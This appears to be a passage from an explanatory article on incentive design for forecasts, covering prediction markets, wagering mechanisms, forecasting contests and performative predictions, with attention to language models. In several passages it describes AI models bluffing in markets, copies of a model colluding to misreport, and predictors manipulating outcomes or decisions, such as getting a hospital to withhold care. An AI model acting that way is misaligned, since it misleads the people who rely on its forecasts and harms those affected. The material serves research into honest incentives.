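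The party leaders' decisions are complements. For an example of substitutes, suppose Alice and Bob each have a poll that correctly predicts an evenly balanced vote 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. These are Alice's average earnings, with b at 100, if she trades honestly at the first opportunity or waits for Bob:

| Information | Alice trades at once | Alice waits |
|---|---|---|
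| Two leaders who must both agree | $22 | $35 |
| Two polls of the same vote | $19 | $13 |

With the polls, Bob's trade would reveal much of what Alice already knows, so she wants to trade before he does. Chen and Waggoner proved that when traders' pieces of information are strong substitutes, and different information always leads to different probabilities, traders reveal what they know as early as possible in every equilibrium. When the pieces are strong complements, traders delay as long as possible. If the pieces aren't strong substitutes, at least one order of trading rules out immediate honesty.

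In the logarithmic market, whether traders have an incentive to be honest often depends on whether their signals are independent once the outcome is known. The polls are, because each is a separate noisy measurement of the same vote. The leaders' decisions are independent before the outcome is known but not afterwards, because if the bill failed and one leader supported it, the other must have opposed it. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) discusses earlier results showing that honest trading is an equilibrium with signals like the polls, while bluffing can be profitable with signals like the leaders' decisions.

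Chen and Waggoner found that for some information no scoring rule makes the signals substitutes, so an organiser can't always fix this by choosing another rule. In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) designed markets in which traders are honest without restrictive conditions on how they influence each other's beliefs. The organiser has to accept a larger possible loss, and Ghoneim and Williamson showed that a smaller one wouldn't be enough.

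### Whether the final price still reflects everything

Traders who delay or bluff don't necessarily prevent the market from reaching the right answer. The share in the two-leader example is separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem its price eventually reflects both decisions in every equilibrium, whatever the starting price. This happens because, as long as the price is wrong, someone has information that makes another trade profitable.

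The theorem concerns the price that trading eventually reaches, so someone who reads the price just after Alice's bluff can still be misled. It also assumes unlimited rounds of trading and fully rational traders who can afford their trades. Galanis cites work showing that prices can fail to reflect traders' information if traders overlook some of the possibilities or dislike bets with unknown odds. He also cites Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, which found that prices included almost all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

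To test whether language models plan ahead, Galanis told some to maximise their payoff in the current round and others to maximise their total payoff over all rounds, taking into account how their trades would affect others' beliefs. The instruction had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the final price. Allowing six or nine rounds instead of three made no difference either. The theorem predicts both results for sophisticated traders, but they would also occur if the models couldn't carry out a plan.

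The models' comments support the second explanation. In 99% of the markets, their public comments were on average shorter than their private explanations and differed from them in content. The difference could be strategic, though public comments may be brief for other reasons. The models were more likely to reveal their signals in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where rounds 3 and 6 are not the end. A strategic trader might reveal its signal at the end of a market, when secrecy no longer has value. In six-round markets, the first two traders made their last trades in rounds 4 and 5, yet they didn't become more open then. Galanis concludes that the models didn't fully understand the dynamic nature of the market.

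A model could still learn to bluff through training. If its reward is the total profit from several trades, training will reinforce a misleading first trade that leads to a larger profit later. A developer can remove this incentive by crediting each trade only with its own profit. This trains the model to act myopically, even if it trades many times.

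## Wagers among several forecasters

In a market, a trader moves the price towards her belief only as far as her budget and caution allow. In a wagering mechanism, each forecaster submits a probability and a separate stake, so someone with little money can still report 99%. Everyone submits once, at the same time, and the mechanism redistributes the stakes according to how well each forecast scores. An observer can read every report instead of only a final price.

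### Betting against the average score

The basic design comes from Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*. Let w be a forecaster's wager and s her score. Her net payout is

w × (s − wager-weighted average of everyone's scores).

Suppose Alice reports that a bill has an 80% chance of passing, Bob reports 50%, and each wagers $1 under the Brier score. If the bill passes, they score −0.04 and −0.25. The average is −0.145, so Alice gains 10.5 cents and Bob loses 10.5. If it fails, they score −0.64 and −0.25, and Alice loses 19.5 cents to Bob. If Alice believes her own figure, she expects to gain

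0.8 × 0.105 − 0.2 × 0.195 = 0.045,

or 4.5 cents. If Bob believes his, he also expects to gain 4.5 cents.

The payouts always sum to zero, so the organiser doesn't have to subsidise them. Nobody can lose more than their wager, and nobody gains by splitting a wager among false identities. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, proved that the Brier version is essentially the only mechanism that treats all forecasters alike, resists false identities, depends only on each person's share of the money, and pays forecasters more when they are more accurate and less when their rivals are.

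To see why honesty is best, separate Alice's score from the others'. If W is the total wagered, her payout equals

w × (W − w)/W × (s − average score of the others).

Her report affects only s. If the other wagers are fixed, she faces an ordinary proper scoring rule, multiplied by a constant.

The theory assumes that beliefs are "immutable", meaning that seeing the other reports would not change Alice's belief. Otherwise she might refuse to bet at all, like a trader in an unsubsidised market. The other wagers can also distort her report. Suppose she thinks the bill has a 50% chance of passing and wagers $1, but expects the others to wager $3 in total if it is going to pass and $1 if it isn't. The factor (W − w)/W is then 3/4 if the bill passes and 1/2 if it fails. Her score counts 1.5 times as much when the bill passes, so she does best by reporting odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

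This bias disappears if the wagers are set in advance, and it is small in a large group. If the others wagered $300 or $100 instead, Alice would report 50.2%. Lambert and colleagues showed that the bias approaches zero as each forecaster's share of the total wager does.

### Profiting from other people's disagreement

Suppose Carol knows nothing about the bill but can guess that Alice will report 80% and Bob 50%. She reports the midpoint, 65%, and wagers $1. Her score is −0.1225 if the bill passes and −0.4225 if it fails. In both cases this is 0.0225 better than the average of Alice's and Bob's scores, so she gains 1.5 cents. Any report from 62% to 66% would also guarantee a profit.

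Chen, Devanur and colleagues showed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that weighted-score wagering offers such a profit, called arbitrage, whenever the other forecasters disagree. Under the Brier score, an average of several forecasts always scores at least as well as the forecasts do on average. Arbitrage is consistent with the proof that honesty is best, because if Carol believed 90%, she would expect to gain 5.7 cents by saying so. But if she were risk-averse, she might prefer a certain 1.5 cents, and the mechanism would then be paying her for information she doesn't have.

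The no-arbitrage version compares Carol's score with the score of the others' combined forecast. With the Brier score and equal wagers, that forecast is 65%. If she also reports 65%, she neither wins nor loses money. If she reports more, she loses money when the bill fails, and if she reports less, she loses money when it passes. The organiser can keep the money that Carol could otherwise have made without risk from the others' disagreement.

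Chen, Liu and Wang (2018) point out in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* that forecasters in both versions risk only a small part of what they wager. Alice staked a dollar but could lose only 19.5 cents. They propose a lottery for the whole pot, in which each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to what the original mechanism would have paid them. Alice would win the $2 with probability 55% if the bill passed and 40% if it failed. Her expected payout is the same, but she can now lose her whole dollar.

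### Making the wager informative

In weighted-score wagering, the best wager is as large as possible for a forecaster who expects to beat the others, and zero for anyone else. The wager therefore reveals only which of these she expects. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, wanted more information from it, because they use wagers as weights when averaging the forecasts of several language models. In their mechanism, WALLA, a forecaster with wager w and score s receives

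w × (s − b − cw).

Here b is a baseline calculated only from the other forecasters' reports and wagers, and c is a positive number the organiser chooses. The term cw² is a charge proportional to the square of the wager.

The proof that honesty is best is short. The forecaster's expected payout is

w × (expected score − expected baseline) − cw².

A forecaster's report affects only her expected score, which a strictly proper rule maximises at her belief. The factor multiplying her score is her own wager, so the others cannot change it. Honest reporting is therefore still best for her, even if seeing the other reports would change her belief.

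Now let A be the amount by which she expects to beat the baseline. Her expected payout is Aw − cw², which peaks at

w = A/(2c)

if A is positive. If A is zero or negative, she should wager nothing. Luo and colleagues set c to 1/2, so the best wager equals the expected advantage. If Bob reports 50% and Alice believes 80%, she expects an advantage of 0.3², or 0.09, and wagers that amount. If she believes 90%, she wagers 0.16. She would also wager 0.16 if she believed 50% and Bob reported 90%. A large wager can therefore come from a forecaster who is very unsure about the event but thinks that the others are too confident.

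These figures are for the case where Alice doesn't treat Bob's report as evidence. If she thinks he is better informed, her expected advantage may be negative. If it is, she wagers nothing, and every report earns her the same. The incentive for honesty is also weak when her wager is small. With a wager of 0.09, misreporting by ten percentage points lowers her expected payoff by only 0.0009.

The baseline can be either the average of the others' scores or the score of their average forecast. Using the average score still allows arbitrage, although the charge limits it. Against Alice and Bob, Carol's best riskless wager would be 0.0225, for a profit of about 0.00025. Using the score of the average forecast removes the arbitrage, but it lets a forecaster gain when a rival's forecast improves. Suppose Carol believes the probability is 60% and two equally weighted rivals report 40% and 80%. Their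 average is also 60%, so she expects no advantage. If the rival at 40% switches to 60%, which Carol considers correct, the average rises to 70% and she expects an advantage of 0.01.

Either way, the organiser may lose money when the more accurate forecasters wager more. With c at 1/2 and Brier scores, the organiser loses at most 0.5 per question, however many forecasters take part. A larger c lowers this limit but makes the wagers smaller.

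### What the WALLA experiments tested

Luo and colleagues tried the mechanism with four small open models, two of them specialised in medicine. Each model's forecast was the set of probabilities it gave to the possible answers. A small separate network took the model's internal activity as input and set the wager. They trained only this network. In some experiments, one randomly chosen model also received a relevant document.

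The table shows how often the combined forecast favoured the right answer. The "central" method used weights from a network with access to the internal activity of all the models. The WALLA figures are for the version with the average-score baseline.

| Questions and models | Equal weights | WALLA | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research, four copies, one with a document | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
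| Medical research, four different models, one with a document | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| Medical exams, four different models | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| General knowledge, four different models | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

WALLA performed nearly as well as the central method without sharing any model's internal activity. Better accuracy didn't always bring better calibration. In the first row, WALLA's expected calibration error was 0.098, worse than the 0.023 for equal weights.

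The clearest evidence that wagers measure more than certainty comes from a synthetic forecasting task in which the private evidence often made the correct forecast less certain. With four copies of a model, weighting each copy by how sure it seemed produced forecasts that were an average distance of 0.44 from the correct probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for equal weights and 0.09 for WALLA. With twelve copies, WALLA's distance rose to 0.24. The informed copy always received the largest weight, but the eleven uninformed copies together still pulled the forecast away from the correct one.

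The method used to train the wagers may have contributed to this. After each question, the program calculated the best wager in hindsight, which is zero whenever the model did worse than the baseline, and trained the network to predict that wager. Suppose a model beats the baseline by 0.2 half the time and loses by 0.2 otherwise. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should wager nothing, but the average of the best wagers in hindsight is 0.1. Luo and colleagues note that their training method encourages models to keep participating. On the general-knowledge questions, where a model could have avoided any loss by always wagering nothing, all four models lost money on average, though for two of them the loss was within the margin of error.

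These experiments don't test the theorem about honest forecasts. The language models were frozen, so they couldn't learn to misreport, and nobody told them about the payouts. The wagers show that a model's internal activity contains information about when it will outperform others. But a separate network extracted that information, and the model may not use it in its own choices. Calibrating one model's forecasts halved its losses on the medical exams, which suggests that the payouts would reward a model for improving its reports.

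### Play-money bets

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) describes a pilot study in which language models chose their own stakes. Three models predicted whether each of six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition they only predicted "yes" or "no", and in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, at even odds. They started with a million coins, and their total bets in each of four rounds couldn't exceed their balance.

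The betting models were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% without bets. With nine runs in each condition, this difference was not statistically significant (p = .089). Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last with bets and by 2.9 without, a significant difference (p = .011), but the betting models had started out less accurate. Besides the payoffs, the prompts also differed in how they addressed the model, with one calling it a "careful forecaster" and the other an "expert gambler".

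Much of the improvement may have come from learning which models were strong. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. A forecaster that always predicted success for the first four and failure for the other two would have been right 86.2% of the time, better than the average in either condition.

Larger bets were more often correct:

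| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The stakes help to rank the predictions, but they can't be converted into probabilities without knowing how the models chose them, so they are a less clear confidence signal than Todasco concludes. In the first round, a risk-neutral bettor would have put about 100,000 coins on each of its ten surest predictions and one coin on each of the other 140, so its stakes would have revealed only which ten it was surest of. More gradual stakes could reflect caution or a habit of spreading money around. One model staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round of one run, although 70% of those predictions were correct.

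The growing bankrolls also complicate the comparison. By the start of the fourth round, the models had an average of 4.3 million coins and could place larger bets. Their accuracy had risen too, from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the fourth, so the relationship between stakes and accuracy partly reflects when the models made the bets. Because the models that didn't bet gave no probabilities, the study can't show whether a stake reveals more than asking a model how confident it is.

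### A single prize for the best forecaster

Many contests rank forecasters by a proper score but give a prize only to the winner. A forecaster then cares about finishing first and not about her average score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of the prize. If she reports 95% while the other still reports 90%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimate to 80%.

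Some real contestants think this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to forecast US college basketball games. He said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

A developer who tests several models and keeps the one with the best score is running a similar contest. Suppose three models forecast ten independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening. One model always reports 70%, one 80% and one 90%. Under the Brier score, the model that reports 90% wins if at most one event fails to happen, which has a 38% chance. The model that reports 70% wins if at least three fail to happen, which has a 32% chance. The accurate model wins only if exactly two fail to happen, which has a 30% chance, so it is the least likely to be chosen. With enough events, the accurate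 model would almost always win.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their alternative is a lottery called ELF. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the mechanism adds

(own score − average score of the others)/n.

The forecaster's report now affects her chance of winning only through her proper score, so honesty is best whatever the others do. In the two-person example, she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 80%, and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%. Because there is only one prize, her attitude to risk doesn't matter, as with the binarized scoring rule.

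The drawback, also visible in those figures, is that a better forecaster has only a slightly better chance of winning. A second mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honest reporting is still the best strategy as long as news about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others.

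### Forecasters who coordinate

Paying each forecaster her own score avoids the problems of a contest, but it lets a group profit by coordinating. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, three experts put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Each receives one plus the Brier score. These are their total payments:

| Reports | If it rains | If it stays dry |
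|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 90% | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 2.52 | 1.92 |

If the experts all report their average, together they gain 0.14 whatever the weather, for the same reason that Carol can make a riskless profit. They can share this gain so that each is better off. The buyer sees a false consensus, so she can't give more weight to the expert she trusts most or learn who was right. She may not even learn their average, because any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7% guarantees the group a profit.

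Copies of one language model could have this problem if they saw different documents, could exchange figures before reporting, and were rewarded for their combined score. They wouldn't need to arrange side payments, since the reward is already shared. Rewarding each copy only for its own score would remove the motive to raise the combined score.

With two forecasters, paying each the difference between their scores prevents a joint profit, because the total is always zero. With more, a smaller group could still profit at the expense of the rest. An earlier proposal by Freeman and colleagues prevented this if nobody could report a probability too close to 0 or 1, but it could require enormous payments. Neyman and Roughgarden found a payment rule that works for every report. With m forecasters, each receives

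s(own report) − (m − 1)² × s(average of the others' reports) + α × r,

where s is one minus twice the squared gap between report and outcome, and r is the probability that the others' average gave to what happened. Only the first term depends on the forecaster's own report, so honesty is best for each one individually. The second term makes any group's total depend only on the average of its members' reports, so the three experts gain nothing by all reporting 60%. For suitable values of α, changing that average always lowers the group's total in at least one outcome.

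This rules out a guaranteed group profit but not a gamble that raises the group's expected total. Suppose three copies of a model all believe an event has a 50% chance, and α is 16, the smallest positive value the theorem allows for three forecasters and a yes-or-no event. If they report honestly, they receive 19.5 in total. If they all report 100%, they receive 39 if the event happens and 9 if it doesn't, an average of 24. Copies that maximised their combined reward would therefore misreport. Under separate Brier scores, three copies with the same belief would maximise their expected total by reporting it.

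## Predictions that change what they predict

Proper scoring rules assume that a forecaster can't affect the event, but announcing a forecast may change what happens. A forecast of a bank run can prompt customers to withdraw their money, and a warning of heavy traffic can send drivers to another road. Researchers call such predictions performative. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* points out that a prediction of high unemployment risk can be self-fulfilling, while a prediction that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can be self-defeating because it can mislead the staff who set treatment priorities.

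Suppose some legislators want to be on the winning side, so that a bill passes with probability 0.3 + 0.5q if a forecaster announces a probability of q. If she announces 60%, the probability is 60%, and her announcement is still her belief after she has made it. A prediction with this property is a fixed point, and in this case there is only one. But if she is paid by the Brier score, it isn't her best report:

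| Announcement | Resulting probability | Loss from misreporting | Loss from uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

Her expected score is −0.3 + 0.1q, so it is highest when she announces that the bill is certain to pass, although she then believes it has an 80% chance. The false report lowers her score by 0.04, but it also makes the vote easier to predict, which raises her score by 0.08. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports a confidence of 0 gains in a similar way, but it controls the event directly.

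### Accuracy and predictability

Let f(q) be the forecaster's belief after she announces q, and let G again be the curve of honest expected scores. The line that touches G at q gives her expected score:

G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q).

As q increases, this changes at the rate

G″(q)(f(q) − q) + G′(q)f′(q).

The term G″(q)(f(q) − q) is the incentive to be accurate, which pulls the report towards f(q). The term G′(q)f′(q) is the incentive to influence the event. G′(q) equals S(q, 1) − S(q, 0), which is how much better the forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. The report itself creates this stake in the event, whereas a homeowner has a stake in a flood before she forecasts it.

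Under the Brier score, G′(q) is 2q − 1, so a forecaster who reports more than 50% gains if the event becomes more likely, and one who reports less than 50% gains if it becomes less likely. Both benefit from a more predictable outcome. Other proper rules can favour the same outcome across the whole range of reports above 0%. If G(q) = q², for example, G′(q) is 2q, and the forecaster gains from making the event more likely.

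At a fixed point the pressure for accuracy is zero, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if the other pressure is zero too. Under the Brier and log scores, this happens only if the fixed point is exactly 50% or the announcement has no influence there. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every smooth, strictly proper rule has this problem. If the influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being the best report.

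### How large the error can be

If the best report isn't 0 or 1, the two pressures balance there, which gives

q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q).

If raising the announcement by one percentage point never changes the event's probability by more than L points, the error is at most L times the size of G′(q)/G″(q). Oesterheld and colleagues derived this bound in a form that covers any number of outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, it limits the error to L/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22L under the log score. In the bill example, where L is 0.5, a forecaster paid by the log score would announce 82%, and the bill would then have a 71% chance of passing. This 11-point error is the largest the bound allows.

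A buyer can reduce the error by choosing a curve that bends sharply relative to its slope. If G(q) = e^(Kq), then G′(q)/G″(q) is 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most L/K. With K at 50, the forecaster would announce 62% and the bill would pass with probability 61%. If the buyer knows a limit on the influence, they can bring the error below any target by choosing a large enough K.

The drawback is that the rule penalises misreports very unevenly. With K at 50, it penalises a given small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily at a belief of two thirds as at a belief of one half. A model trained on this rule might therefore forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this problem, and that the problem grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

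With more than two outcomes, even extreme stakes can't rule out error. Reports on three outcomes form a triangle, and G is a bowl above it. Suppose moving the report sideways, along one of the bowl's contour lines, pushes the true probabilities uphill towards a better score. To discourage this, the bowl would have to bend sharply along the contour relative to its steepness, which would require the contour to curve tightly. But a contour that encloses much of the triangle can't curve tightly everywhere. So when the influence is small, some error roughly proportional to L remains possible under any proper rule.

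Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score, where the forecasts had randomly chosen linear influences on the outcome probabilities. In 948 cases, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities, about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. It was on average 0.15 away from the fixed point. The error depended somewhat more on how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal chances than on the strength of the influence.

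### Several fixed points, or none

Even a forecaster who always reports a fixed point may do harm when there are several. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Each would be honest, but an announcement of 90% makes a run nine times as likely as one of 10%.

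A proper score doesn't depend on which fixed point is better for the customers. Because G is convex, the expected score is always highest at the lowest or the highest fixed point, never at one in between. The Brier score gives −0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the AI would be indifferent between making a run likely and making it unlikely. If it could report any number, it would score best by reporting that a run was certain, which would make the actual chance of a run 95%.

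Some forecasting problems have no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any prediction up to 70% leads to a 90% chance of death, and any higher prediction leads to a 20% chance, so no prediction can be right. The best report under the Brier score is 70%, which is 20 percentage points too low and leaves the patient without the extra care.

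### Which training methods find fixed points

Whether training leads to a fixed point depends on whether the training credits a report with its effect on the outcome. Suppose a developer announces a model's forecasts, collects the outcomes, retrains the model to match them, and repeats. If the model first gives the bill a 100% chance, its next forecasts are 80%, 70% and 65%, approaching 60%. The process converges because each change in the forecast moves the probability by only half as much. In the bank example, forecasts that start above 60% approach 90%, and those that start below 60% approach 10%. For the hospital patients, the forecast keeps alternating between 90% and 20%.

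A network that outputs its probability as a number can also learn in small steps. If the program ignores the report's effect on the outcome, which programmers call a stop-gradient, then after an outcome y the Brier score changes with the report q at the rate 2(y − q). On average this rate is 2(f(q) − q), which is zero only at a fixed point.

A policy gradient can have a different result because it compares the rewards of different reports, including any advantage from the outcomes they cause. If the model announces 100% on some bills and 60% on similar ones, the 100% reports average −0.20 and the honest 60% reports average −0.24, so training reinforces the 100% reports. Developers usually train language models' written forecasts this way.

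One way to limit the problem is to sample several reports, announce only one, and score them all against the outcome that follows. If the reports are close together, a more predictable outcome raises all their scores by nearly the same amount, and subtracting the group's average from each score removes that gain.

The incentive to influence outcomes can return in other ways. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a developer who selects learning algorithms by their total score would favour those that influence outcomes. Hudson adds that a model might learn to search for the prediction with the highest expected score, or might be trained only on past events and then have to predict one that its forecast can affect. In a discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson doubts that the incentives produced by training only on events the predictions can't affect would carry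 over as intended. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that even a predictor trained with stop-gradients may influence outcomes to find a fixed point, with possibly harmful results.

### Advice on decisions

A forecast often affects the outcome only through someone's decision. The hospital could therefore ask for two forecasts, one for each level of care. The honest answers are a 20% chance of death with extra care and 90% without it.

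However, the hospital sees only the outcome of the care it gives, so it can't score the other forecast. If the predictor is honest, the patient gets extra care and the predictor's expected Brier score is −0.16. If it instead reports a false 95% with extra care and an accurate 90% without, the hospital withholds the care, so nobody can check the false forecast, and the expected score rises to −0.09.

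In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem when the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Prediction markets have the same weakness if traders bet on the result of each possible action and the organiser cancels the bets on actions not taken.

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed that a decision maker can restore the incentive to report honestly by choosing at random, giving every action some chance, and dividing each score by the probability with which it chose the action taken. If the hospital chose the worse-looking option for 1% of patients, it would multiply the scores in those cases by 100. On average, the predictor would then be scored as if the hospital had tested both forecasts. But the hospital would have to deny some patients care that it expected to save them.

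In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked what a decision maker can learn from an expert without randomising. The expert recommends an action and predicts its results, and the decision maker follows the recommendation. They proved that the payment can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected benefit, but nothing else. If the payment also rewarded accuracy about something else, such as how much the results might vary, the expert would be led to recommend actions with predictable results.

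The suitable payments work like selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. Suppose the expert reports an expected benefit of m and receives

m × u − m²/2,

where u is the actual benefit. This is what he would get by buying shares at every price from 0 to m. If the true expected benefit is μ, his expected payment is μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2. He therefore does best to report m = μ and to recommend the action with the highest μ. In the hospital example, let u be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Recommending extra care earns the expert an average of 0.32, compared with 0.005 for recommending against it. Apart from a factor of two, this is the RLCR reward, which leads a model to choose its likeliest answer for the same reason.

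With only two outcomes, the expected benefit also reveals the probability, but with three it may not. Suppose full recovery is worth 1, survival with a disability 0.5 and death 0. The expert earns the same whether he reports certain disability or a 50% chance each of recovery and death, because the expected benefit is 0.5 in both cases.

The result also limits how a decision maker can pay several experts when any of them might have information that changes the decision. The decision maker can't let any expert profit from the project's failure, so experts can't bet against it as traders can in an ordinary prediction market. The decision maker also can't pay experts according to how much their reports changed the forecast.

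### Two predictors in competition

Hudson objects that paying an expert in shares requires the decision maker to put a value on every outcome, which is difficult for a powerful AI system with wide-ranging effects. The alternative in *Joint Scoring Rules* is to consult two predictors and pay each one

own score − rival's score,

using only their forecasts for the action taken. With more predictors, each receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores. For each action, the decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast.

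Suppose both predictors mislead the hospital by reporting a 95% chance of death with extra care and 90% without. The hospital withholds extra care, and each predictor receives zero. If one switches to an honest 20% for extra care, the hospital acts on that forecast, and the honest predictor beats its rival by an average of 0.75², or about 0.56. A predictor can also gain by correcting a forecast that is too optimistic. If both say that only 5% of patients will die without extra care, one can change its forecast to the correct 90% while the hospital still follows the other, and it gains 0.85², or about 0.72.

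Once both predictors are honest, neither can gain by steering the hospital towards a more predictable option, because that would improve the rival's score equally. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium of this game, the decision maker takes the best action and all forecasts for it are honest. Forecasts for rejected actions may be somewhat inaccurate, but a predictor that badly overstates the risk of a rejected action can give its rival a chance to gain. Suppose the best treatment has a 20% risk of death and a rejected one has a 30% risk, which one predictor reports as 90%. If the rival reports 19% for the rejected treatment, the hospital switches to it, and the rival wins because its forecast is closer to the truth. To get honest forecasts for more actions, the decision maker can choose at random among those they would be willing to take, without risking a disastrous one. They can also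 search a long list by comparing one half with the other, then repeating this within the better half, so a thousand actions take about ten comparisons.

Hudson's uniqueness theorem covers scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike and can provide these incentives whatever the decision maker prefers. Any such rule must reward each predictor with its score minus the average of its rivals' scores, and can vary only by adding an amount that depends on the rivals' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

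The theorems assume that all the predictors have the same information. If one of them knew more about certain actions, its expected lead would depend on which action the decision maker took, and it would have a reason to steer the choice. The theorems also require the predictors to compete. If two copies of a model were maximising their combined payment, they would have no incentive to be honest, because the total is always zero.

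Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision maker was more likely to choose actions with a higher predicted benefit. The training program calculated how changing a forecast would affect the decision, so the predictor could learn to manipulate the decision.

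With an ordinary log score, the predictor became very accurate about the actions taken. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With competitive scoring, accuracy on both measures and the decision maker's results kept improving, whether the rival was an identical copy or the program randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two different forecasts. An identical copy always gets the same score, so any benefit from changing the decision cancels out and only the incentive to be accurate remains.

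In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between two different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the incentive for it. Hudson suggests that when forecasts differ, the more accurate predictor gains if the decision maker chooses an action its rival has misjudged. The predictors were small networks trained with full access to the decision maker's choice rule, so the results don't show how well the method would work for language models advising people.

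### Forecasts that depend on the response

Asking for a separate forecast for each action is an example of a more general method that Boeken and colleagues proposed in 2025. Suppose a government always imposes social distancing when the forecast is for many Covid-19 cases, and this prevents the cases. When the forecast is for few cases, the government does nothing, and many cases follow. No single forecast can then be correct. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and these predictions remain true whatever the government does.

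This works only if the response accounts for the forecast's whole effect on the outcome. If people also stayed at home because of the forecast, the number of cases without official distancing would still depend on the forecast, and the forecaster would have to condition on people's behaviour too. The response and the outcome also can't share a hidden cause, such as a new variant that both prompts distancing and raises cases. Boeken and colleagues proved that if we know only which variables can affect which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the response separates the forecast from the outcome in this way.

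Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may have no reason to report it, as the hospital example shows. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scores fail in general, even if every response has some chance of occurring. They offer two remedies.

One option is to pay the forecaster the decision maker's actual benefit plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions. In the hospital example, extra care raises the chance of survival from 10% to 80%. If survival is worth 1, extra care adds 0.7 to the expected benefit, so an accuracy bonus of at most 0.5 can't make it worthwhile to recommend against it. The bonus then gives the forecaster a strict incentive to truthfully report all the probabilities for the recommended action. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it allows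 for actions that are almost equally good. The decision maker therefore has to know in advance that the actions differ by some minimum amount.

The other remedy is to penalise only the misreport, (f(q) − q)², and not the uncertainty of the outcome. The decision maker doesn't know f(q) but can estimate the penalty from several cases with the same forecast and response. If the event happens in a fraction h of n cases, the estimate is

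(h − q)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1),

where the subtracted term corrects for chance variation in h. On average this equals the true penalty, even with only two cases. In the bill example, announcing 100% would have an expected penalty of 0.04 and announcing 60% would have none. In the bank example, all three fixed points would have a penalty of zero, so the AI would no longer prefer the extreme ones.

But the method needs repeated outcomes with the same probability, so it may work for a hospital but not for a single vote in parliament. It also doesn't score forecasts for rejected actions. A predictor that reports a 95% chance of death with extra care and 90% without no longer gains by misleading the hospital, but its expected penalty is still zero because its forecast for the care patients receive is correct.

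## Scoring reports when the outcome cannot be checked

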